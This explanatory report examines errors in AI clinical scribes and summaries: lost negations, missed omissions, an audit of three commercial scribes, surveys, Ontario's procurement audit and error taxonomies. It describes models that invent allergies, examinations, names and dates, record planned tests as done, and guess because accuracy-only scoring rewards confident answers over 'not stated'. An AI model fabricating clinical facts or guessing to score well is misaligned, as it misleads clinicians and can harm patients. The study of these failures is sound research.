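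This suggests, though neither team tested it, that models should make more mistakes with surprising negations in clinical text than with routine ones. Emphysema usually comes from smoking, so when summarizing notes, a model might be more likely to give a smoking history to a man with emphysema who has never smoked than to reverse a routine "denies rash".

Clinical notes also differ from the test prompts in ways that could matter. Zhou and colleagues used short templates with an explicit negating word. They didn't study words such as "seldom" or "nobody", let alone "denies" before a list of ten symptoms. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and lacked the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Yoon and colleagues found that the failure persists in larger assistants, but for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 they could observe only the answers. Those models may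 process negation differently internally.

### Why a gap is hard to notice

Unlike a negated finding, missing information leaves no words in the text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asked them for the missing lines, a task that a short conventional program could do perfectly. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

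| Model | Average F1 | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% |
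| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 30.2% | 45.0% | 31.3% |

The models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored nearly 99.5%.

Fu and colleagues think models miss deletions because of how attention works. Each position in the text has a "key", a list of numbers that helps determine how much an attention head draws on that position. A deleted line has no keys, so a head can't attend to it, whereas an inserted line has keys that stand out from those of the surrounding poem. To test this explanation, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

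The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help a human proofreader too. The problem also can't be an absolute limit of attention, since two models scored over 95% on the number sequences. Their reasoning was often several times as long as the document, so they may have achieved these scores by working through the original line by line. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

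Fu and colleagues didn't test medical text, though they expected it to be harder. The closest clinical evidence is in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which found that LLM judges were close to chance at detecting omissions from clinical notes. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one. Like the marker, the list gives the model something to search for.

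This account explains why models overlook omissions better than it explains why they leave facts out of summaries. A model drafting a summary has the whole source in its input, and may drop a drug allergy because it treats the allergy as unimportant or runs short of space.

It also only partly explains errors with missing context. Models usually detected the gaps in Huang and colleagues' puzzles, and GPT-5.5 with full reasoning rarely chose the wrong patient description in Watanabe and colleagues' pairs. Those descriptions never had a line about the missing fact, but the rules of a medical score list every item to check. Where no such list exists, a blank heading could serve the same purpose. An entry such as "Allergies: not asked" gives the model text to attend to, which it lacks when the line is left out.

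### Why a guess beats "not stated"

Models can fail to notice that information is missing, and they can also invent it. The best-known explanation for these inventions comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, who argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing both reward guessing. They developed the argument in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

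The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Some things follow patterns that a model can learn, such as spelling. Others, such as a stranger's birthday, don't. Kalai and colleagues show that a model which can't tell true statements from false ones must also produce false ones. In simplified form, their result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

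The misclassification rate is how often using the model's probabilities to classify statements as true or false gives the wrong answer, in a test where half the statements are true. V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. It can't separate the true date from the 364 false ones, so it misclassifies half the test. Here δ is zero, and the error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, the same as picking a date at random. More generally, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

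A model can't learn a particular patient's allergies from its training text. If the consultation doesn't mention allergies either, a model trained to continue text plausibly may still write "no known allergies", because so many clinical notes contain that phrase.

Developers then train models further to reduce such errors. The argument continues that they judge the results mainly by accuracy, which scores both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

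Penalising errors changes when a model should answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L when it answers. It should therefore answer only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

Suppose a test asks about drug allergies in a clinic where four in five patients have none. If the records don't mention allergies, always answering "none" scores an average of 0.8 points under ordinary scoring, while "not stated" scores zero. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, "none" would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, and "not stated" would be the better choice.

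The incentive to guess is weaker when a test asks about allergies in a patient's record, because the answer key can make "not stated" the correct answer, so a guess earns no points. It is stronger for exam-style questions about diagnosis. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that it is also stronger for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess can score, than for open ones, where a model needs some relevant knowledge to benefit from guessing.

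### How much does the scoring explain?

Changing the reward changes how often models guess. In ordinary training on short factual questions, a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for admitting uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B also earned the point for admitting uncertainty. The model had rarely declined to answer before, but afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" involves a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding wrong answers, and that a moderate reward reduced errors without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

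These experiments show that rewards can cause or prevent guessing, but they don't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from leaderboards. Vempala, who co-wrote the original work, called it "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* version added a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. Each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated how the test would score errors, the same method gave better scores at every penalty tried.

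That test supports the claim about what developers have reason to choose, and it also shows that explaining the stakes isn't enough. Without the double-checking, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

One objection is that no scoring system can eliminate the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can match the correct answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that completed everything with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Both claims can be true, because such a model would avoid falsehoods but give no useful answers. The proof also does little to establish whether a model can leave an allergy field blank when nobody mentioned allergies.

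Human preferences may also contribute. After pretraining, developers commonly train a model further to give answers that people rate highly, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. This could encourage models to guess, and it may explain why some summaries change "possible pneumonia" to the more confident "pneumonia". However, the paper's argument is about chatbot answers in general, not summaries of clinical notes.

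Others doubt that companies will change the incentives. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* quotes a critic, Xing, who argues that consumers want confident answers and that checking for uncertainty costs money. But Xing accepts that the extra cost may be worthwhile where mistakes are expensive, which is true of medicine.

Evidence from inside models also suggests that guessing isn't simply a failure to detect missing information. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, which resembles asking about a fact missing from a patient's record. The study compared each model's scores, just before it wrote its first word, for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of a refusal, such as "I don't know".

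When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the difference between these scores ranked them correctly 81% of the time on average. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to a subset of each model's components, typically about 5%. The components that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour declining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

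Weakness can't be the whole explanation, though, because amplifying the later parts a thousandfold hardly reduced the wrong answers. The signal was also least accurate on the passage questions, where it ranked only 64% of pairs correctly in the smallest Llama model. A small model asked about a fact missing from a record may therefore often lack a reliable internal signal that the fact is missing.

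Clinical tests show the behaviour that these theories predict, but they don't show which cause is responsible. In ClinDet-Bench, for instance, models often assumed that an unmentioned finding was absent. A model could make that mistake because it overlooked the missing information, because most patients don't have the finding, or because its training rewarded a firm answer. Separating these causes would take an experiment that changes only the training reward, or only whether the patient's record marks the information as missing.

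## What errors do AI scribes in use put into patients' notes?

Three commercial AI scribes made at least one verified error in 31.3% of the notes they drafted for an audit in August 2026. One recorded an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) as done when the clinic still had to arrange it. Another recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy. The audit used recorded and scripted consultations, so its error rate may not apply to ordinary clinics. Doctors who use scribes with their own patients report similar errors, but they can only report the ones they notice.

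### How the audit found errors

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. The consultations include 57 recordings from UK general practice, with real clinicians and actors as patients, and 45 simulated visits to US clinics. The team wrote the other 40 and seeded 30 of them with details that scribes tend to mishandle.

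Scribes B and C processed audio and wrote one note per consultation. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote two notes in different formats. Together they produced 565 notes, most between 9 and 11 August 2026 and the rest in June.

Language models did most of the checking, in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript 12 times. Eleven of these searches each looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose or a reversed denial, and the twelfth looked for anything else. They proposed 13,678 possible errors.
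2. The same model rated how important each one was, and 5,898 passed as high or medium.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each of these, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so. Both accepted 423 and both rejected 4,663.
4. GPT-5.4 settled the 812 cases on which they disagreed. It accepted 195, which brought the total to 618 verified findings.

Claude Opus 5 was therefore reviewing its own proposals, but it rejected 90.6% of them, while the other reviewer, GPT-5.5, rejected 81.3%.

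Two clinicians then checked samples without knowing what the models had decided. A doctor on the team confirmed 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician from outside the team confirmed all 12 in a different sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Either the models rejected many real errors and 31.3% is too low, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags, which would make their confirmations weak evidence. The samples are too small to show which explanation is right.

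Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They published their prompts and all 618 findings, but not the names of the three products or the text of the notes. Other researchers can therefore repeat the method on any scribe but can't check the figures for these three.

### One note in three

The 31.3% is 177 of the 565 notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings and 28.3% for the US visits, but the team's own scripts lowered the overall rate, with 18.3% for those with planted details and 13.5% for the others. The rate depends even more on how strictly the reviewers judge. In a sample, a more lenient instruction raised the share of notes with an error from 28% to 97%.

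There are fewer errors than findings, because several searches could report the same mistake. For instance, 18 findings concern illnesses attributed to the wrong relative, such as a grandmother's breast cancer recorded as the mother's. All 18 come from a single note that one product, Scribe C, wrote for one consultation. A model grouped findings that one correction would fix, which reduced the 618 findings to about 265 distinct errors. Another grouping method gave between 352 and 529.

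Fox and colleagues graded 476 of the findings, or three-quarters, as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. This share doesn't apply to all scribe errors, because the earlier steps had already removed most of the trivial ones.

The products had very different error rates:

| Scribe | Input | Notes | Notes with a verified error | Findings per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
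| A | Transcript | 282 | 21.3% | 0.45 |
| B | Audio | 141 | 40.4% | 1.53 |
| C | Audio | 142 | 42.3% | 1.94 |

These figures can't be used to rank the products. Scribe A never had to recognise speech, so it couldn't mishear a drug name. The order also changes with the counting method. Scribe C has the highest rate in the table, but excluding invented identities and dates lowers its rate by 12 points, and it is then no longer the highest. Scribes B and C also swap places under the more lenient review, as measured by the share of proposed errors the reviewer accepts.

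Switching products may not avoid the problem. Fox and colleagues sorted the findings into 11 broad families, each of which appeared in the notes of at least two products. They also cite an evaluation of four scribes at an Oxford hospital trust, in which accuracy varied with the clinical workflow but not with the product.

A clustering program divided most of the findings into 17 narrower types. The table shows the 12 most relevant to negation, uncertain plans and missing information.

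| Subject | Error | Findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Swelling or redness recorded as denied | 16 | 4 |
| Negation | Advice nobody gave, or negative history nobody asked about | 20 | 8 |
| Negation | Urgent warning sign turned into routine follow-up | 10 | 4 |
| Plans and choices | Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 |
| Plans and choices | Alternatives recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 |
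| Plans and choices | Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 |
| Missing information | Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 |
| Missing information | "Yesterday" or similar turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 |
| Missing information | Year invented for a vague onset | 21 | 2 |
| Missing information | History written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 |
| Missing information | Unmeasured or garbled value among the vital signs | 13 | 4 |
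| Several | Allergies or drugs wrong or left out | 111 | 33 |

The types found in only one to four consultations show that an error can happen, but not how often it does.

### Denials and warnings

In one consultation, a patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination showed swelling and redness. Scribe C wrote that the patient denied both. Only Scribes B and C recorded such false denials. These errors occurred in four consultations, so they affected at most eight of the two scribes' 283 notes, or under 3%.

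Reversals of this kind seem to be much rarer than fabrications. The search for reversed denials led to 24 verified findings, while the search for fabricated content led to 97. This fits language models' high scores on short, explicit negations in written reports.

Scribes also invented negative findings and advice. In one case, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the scribe recorded that the patient had been told about them during the current visit.

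Fox and colleagues also classify downgraded warnings as negation errors, although nothing in them is literally denied. One clinician told a patient to make contact urgently if they suddenly gained weight, which can be a sign of fluid retention. In Scribe A's note, the instruction for weight gain was to book a routine appointment. The ten findings of this type came from all three products, and all were graded critical.

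### Plans, choices and retractions

The scribes more often recorded something uncertain as definite than added a false denial. In the ECG case, the clinician planned to arrange the test with reception if a slot was free, but Scribe C recorded it as done in the clinic that day. A colleague who read the note might look for the result instead of booking the test. Another clinician discussed a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescribed. Of the 46 findings about planned tests and alternatives, 44 were graded critical.

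The true number is probably higher. The search for plans or possibilities recorded as definite produced 552 candidates, and the reviewing models accepted only 25, the lowest share for any type of error. The models had to reject any candidate that could be defended, and a note that sounds slightly too definite is easy to defend.

People correct themselves aloud, which creates a difficulty that written notes rarely have. One clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint that keeps the thumb still) and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made the same kind of mistake. The 11 findings amount to about two distinct errors. Fox and colleagues couldn't place them in any of the published categories, since the clinician had mentioned the splint and the note didn't reverse a finding. The scribes had recorded a withdrawn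 proposal as the final decision. Tests based on written records would probably miss this weakness, because a clinician who is typing deletes the mistake.

Scribe A sometimes left a tentative diagnosis out of the note altogether. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms were "suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". The note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis, so a later reader couldn't see the reason for the plan. This type of error accounts for 53 findings from 22 consultations, all from Scribe A. It occurred in both of the product's note formats, which suggests that the way the product structures its notes causes the error.

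### Names, dates and examinations from nowhere

When a recording didn't establish who the patient was, the scribes often filled in identifying details anyway. Scribe C's note described a man who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman", even though his name suggested he was male. When another patient's name was inaudible, the same product called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The 93 findings of this type correspond to about 49 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the scribes left an unknown name or sex blank, so it isn't clear whether they usually made one up.

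The scribes treated vague timing similarly. One patient's pain had "started yesterday", and Scribe C dated it to 9 August 2026, the day before the team ran the recording. In a real clinic, a scribe would have the date of the visit and could often work out "yesterday" correctly. The test setup does less to explain the change from "last December" to December 2025, because the patient's stated age contradicted that year.

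Invented examinations are harder to excuse, because a doctor can't feel an abdomen or listen to a chest over the telephone. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C still wrote a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The description came from the conversation, but putting it in that section implied that the clinician had seen the rash. All 42 findings of this type were graded critical, and they came from ten consultations whose transcripts show that no examination took place. The team doesn't know how many of the other consultations were remote, so it can't calculate a rate.

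The same change of source also affected measurements. One patient had taken their own temperature at home, and Scribe C listed it with the vital signs as if someone had measured it during the visit. The note also changed the value from 37°C to 13.7°C, which is impossible in a patient who is talking. That error is easy to notice, but if Scribe C had copied 37°C correctly, nothing would have shown that the patient had taken the reading.

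The most common type of error, with 111 findings, concerns allergies and drugs, and most of these errors are omissions. In one consultation, the patient answered a question about allergies, but Scribe B's note recorded a new prescription without mentioning them. A pharmacist who read the note couldn't tell that anyone had asked about allergies.

The aspirin case involved the opposite error. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, and Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so the invented allergy could lead them to withhold a treatment the patient needs. A safe note would have recorded the answer as unclear.

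Other errors of this type are wrong drugs or doses, which involve neither negation nor missing information. Scribe C replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. It also changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an allergy tablet. Scribe B recorded a paracetamol dose as one tablet at a time instead of up to two.

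### What testing without a patient record inflates

The scribes in the audit had less information than many of them would have in a clinic. A scribe connected to a hospital's record system may receive the patient's name, sex and date of birth before anyone speaks. None of the scribes in the audit had a patient record, and any consultation date they had came from their own software.

To estimate the effect, Fox and colleagues recalculated the rate without the findings that a record would be most likely to prevent.

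| Findings counted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|
| All | 31.3% |
| Without invented names and sexes | 27.3% |
| Without those or the calendar dates | 24.8% |

The first and last rows differ by about 37 notes whose only verified errors were invented identities or dates. The other 140 or so notes would still count because they contained at least one other error.

The 24.8% figure assumes that a connected record would prevent every error in those two groups and none of the others, so even this figure isn't an estimate of the rate in a clinic with connected records. A medication list might well have stopped Scribe C from replacing ibuprofen with nifedipine. But records can be out of date, and the audit didn't test what a scribe does when the record lists a drug that the patient has stopped taking. A record also wouldn't help with the errors about the ECG, the antibiotics or the splint,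 because they concern what happened during the visit.

Other features of the test may have made the scribes look better than they are. Real consultations are longer and messier than the recordings, which used actors and were all in English. The audit also has no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than doctors writing their own notes.

### What doctors report from their own clinics

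The main randomised trial of scribes in ordinary practice measured errors only through surveys. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025, so the products it tested are now nearly two years old. Physicians given a scribe used it in roughly 15,000 visits, only about a third of their total.

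They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", averaging 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The pronoun errors suggest that a scribe can get a person's sex wrong in live use too, so testing without a patient's record doesn't fully explain the problem.

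The trial reported one mild adverse event, which is reassuring but weak evidence that scribes are safe. It lasted two months at a single medical centre, so it could have missed rare or delayed harm. If a scribe leaves an allergy out of a note, for example, the patient might not be harmed until another doctor prescribes the drug a year later.

In an earlier pilot, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and evaluated 356 of them. The most common error was accidental omission, which occurred in 18% of the evaluated notes. The physicians judged that 19 notes (5.3%) had errors that risked serious or imminent harm if nobody corrected them. They were evaluating notes from their own visits, so they knew what the patient had said, but they could have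 forgotten a detail that the scribe left out.

UK general practitioners report errors more often. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 of them in August 2025, 141 of whom used a scribe, mostly Heidi Health. Of these users, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, and 32% found errors often or always. Twenty of the 141 rated the errors as significant to critical, and about half rated them as minor or insignificant.

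The doctors considered some consultations riskier than others:

| Situation | Users who reported more errors |
|---|---|
| Several patients or carers in the room | 38% |
| Complex medical history | 35% |
| Patient's first language isn't English | 31% |
| Speech impairment | 21% |
| Noisy surroundings | 20% |
| Cognitive impairment | 13% |

When several people are in the room, a scribe has to identify who is speaking and whose illness they are describing. If a daughter mentions her own chest pains during her father's appointment, the scribe could easily record them as his. The survey had no questions about particular types of error, so it can't show whether this happens often.

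Still, 55% of users rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. One doctor commented that the notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice". A note that turns a doctor's tentative impression into a firm diagnosis may read better than the original, so a high rating doesn't rule out this kind of error.

The survey probably attracted doctors with an interest in technology. Blease and colleagues didn't check any notes, so the survey could include only the errors that doctors had found. While 41% of the doctors corrected nearly all their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Doctors in the second group may have had scribes that worked well, or they may not have read the drafts closely.

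*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language AI scribe at a heart clinic. It misheard nebivolol, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, and wrote "patient rapporteert geen lol" ("patient reports no fun"), turning a drug the patient was taking into a negated finding. After another patient described their history of cancer, the draft included "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which turned a past illness into a current instruction from a cardiologist. The clinic caught the chemotherapy line. Both errors would be obvious to the doctor who had just seen the patient, but a misheard drug that became a plausible symptom would be much harder to spot.

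### Official tests of scribes

The most detailed government audit comes from Canada. Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, tested scribes before it approved 20 vendors from which doctors could buy. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments and found that all 20 approved products had made errors:

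- Nine products fabricated information. Some notes included "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses, and others added blood tests or a referral for therapy to the treatment plan.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one that the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

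"No masses found" is the most dangerous kind of invented negative finding, because it implies that someone checked for a lump. A doctor who later read the note might put off an examination, believing it had already been done.

These figures count products that made an error at least once, so they don't mean that 60% of notes contain the wrong drug. The tested versions date from before April 2025, when the approved list took effect, and the products may have improved since. But the vendors produced their notes offline and unobserved, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. They did have to declare that they hadn't edited the notes. Any bias in the test probably favoured the products.

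Accuracy also had little influence on which products Ontario approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for a vendor's presence in the province. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so a product could have scored zero on it and still passed. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

CP24 (2026) reported that Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred during testing and that doctors make the final decisions. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are careful and people review the notes. Both arguments depend on doctors reading the drafts, but Ontario didn't require the software to make doctors confirm they had read them. The auditor recommended adding that requirement.

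The US Veterans Health Administration compared AI scribes with human clinicians, which neither the Ontario tests nor the three-scribe audit did. According to NEJM Clinician, 11 scribes and a group of clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know whether a scribe or a person had written each note scored them for accuracy, thoroughness and other qualities. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that the scribes scored lower in all ten areas, and that their main weaknesses were thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The human notes also scored better in two visits with accented speech, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The clinicians may have written more careful notes for a study than they would at the end of a busy day, so the gap in ordinary practice could be smaller.

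Good overall ratings can hide important errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six scribes for primary care and rated the medical notes of three as excellent and those of the other three as good. Yet every product left something out, and none was consistently free of errors. A buyer could not tell from the ratings alone whether the missing information was trivial or clinically important, such as an allergy.

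The Ontario auditor pointed to apparently stricter guidance in England from April 2025, which told health service organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But Fox and colleagues note that in July 2026 the British regulator decided that a scribe which only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the health service uses 27 scribes, none of which is regulated as a device, and also covers errors that patients found.

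England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) began investigating the use of scribes in hospitals in August 2026. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes HSSIB's concern that hospitals are adopting the technology while its safety implications are "not fully understood". HSSIB also found signs that hospitals' systems for reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks, so a low number of reports would not show that scribes are safe. The investigation will examine how scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm. HSSIB's *The use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* says the report is expected in summer 2027.

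## How are the errors classified and counted, and why do published rates differ?

Published error rates for AI-written notes range from about 1.5% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from what researchers counted and how strictly they told reviewers to judge, so a reader can't compare two rates without knowing both. Most classification schemes have no separate category for a denied symptom recorded as present or a tentative diagnosis recorded as certain, and they can't capture questions the clinician forgot to ask.

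### Two ways to sort the errors

*Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose and colleagues, 2025) separates problems with an AI system's input from problems with its output, and sorts the output errors into four classes. The examples below come from *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), which applied these classes to two commercial AI scribes.

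- Omission: the note leaves out key information, such as which ear an examination finding refers to.
- Addition: the note includes inappropriate or irrelevant information, such as flare-ups that the patient hadn't brought up.
- Wrong output: the information is incorrect, such as contrast dye linked to the wrong test.
- Irrelevant or misplaced text: the information is correct but doesn't belong, such as a long passage about steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit.

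*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) first divides errors into hallucinations and omissions. A hallucination is a fabrication if nobody said it, a negation if the note negates a clinically relevant fact, a causality error if the model guesses at a cause, and a contextual error if the model mixes unrelated topics. "Fabrication" is therefore narrower here than in its usual sense, which covers any unsupported information. Omissions are grouped by whether the missing information concerns the current problem, the patient's background (including drugs and allergies), or the explanations and plan.

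### Where a lost "no" ends up

The placements in this table follow from the published definitions, though reviewers could reasonably disagree about some of them.

| What happened | Hose | Asgari |
|---|---|---|
| "Denies chest pain" became "chest pain" | Wrong output | Negation, probably |
| Reported chest pain became "denies chest pain" | Wrong output | Negation |
| "Possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia" | Wrong output | No clear place |
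| The patient denied chest pain, and the note leaves this out | Omission | Omission |
| Nobody asked about allergies, and the note has "no known allergies" | Addition | Fabrication |
| Nobody asked about allergies, and the note doesn't mention them | No error | No error |

Hose's scheme puts a reversed denial in the same class as a wrong dose, so readers can't tell from the "wrong output" total how many denials a scribe reversed. Asgari's scheme counts negations separately, but its definition doesn't make clear whether a dropped "no" belongs in that category, because the resulting note affirms something instead of negating it.

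Errors that state an uncertain diagnosis as definite, such as writing "pneumonia" for "possible pneumonia", do not fit any of Asgari's types well. Fabrication is the closest, but a reviewer who searches the transcript for evidence of pneumonia will find the word and may accept the sentence.

The last row shows the most serious gap. Both schemes compare the note with the conversation, so they can't measure missing context. If a doctor sees a young woman with abdominal pain and never asks about pregnancy, a note that faithfully records the visit gets a perfect score.

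Studies also define "hallucination" differently. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits. They counted an error as a hallucination only if the correct information was absent from the original note, and as an inaccuracy otherwise. One summary reported a negative HINTS exam (a bedside eye test that helps distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem) as positive. Williams and colleagues counted that as an inaccuracy, but under Asgari's scheme it would be a hallucination.

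Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors. But 15 of the 48 hallucinations arose because the hospital had blanked out parts of the notes for privacy and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. Ordinary notes don't have such blanks, so the 42% is probably too high for normal use, though filling them in is another example of a model guessing at missing information.

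Broad error categories can hide a dangerous false denial. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a 2026 test of a scribe that uses video, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". The paper lists this error under "patient details", along with nine wrong dates of birth.

Even teams that share a scheme may use it differently. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, classed 12 of the 19 hallucinations it found as contextual. These were mostly outdated assessments that the software presented as current, which differ considerably from Asgari's "unrelated topics".

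Newer schemes fill some of the gaps. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study of discharge documents written for patients, has seven categories. One covers ambiguous wording and unsafe simplification, and another covers contradictions.

### 12,999 sentences

Asgari and colleagues checked more sentences by hand than any earlier study of AI-written notes they knew of. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures. Each experiment produced 25 notes, mostly from simulated UK general practice consultations. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, so they had a commercial interest in the results.

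Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors graded 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The 191 hallucinations were 82 fabrications, 56 negations, 33 contextual errors and 20 causality errors.

Negations made up 29% of the hallucinations and occurred in about one in every 232 sentences. Asgari and colleagues considered them the most worrying type. Most were in the plan section of the note, where they contradicted what the doctor had said. A colleague who reads only the note can't tell whether it is right.

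The doctors also found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) contained relevant information missing from the notes. They graded 286 of these omissions (16.7%) as major.

There were nine omissions for every hallucination, even though the omission rate (3.45%) was only a little over twice the hallucination rate (1.47%). The omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, while the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences, and the transcripts were nearly four times as long as the notes. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

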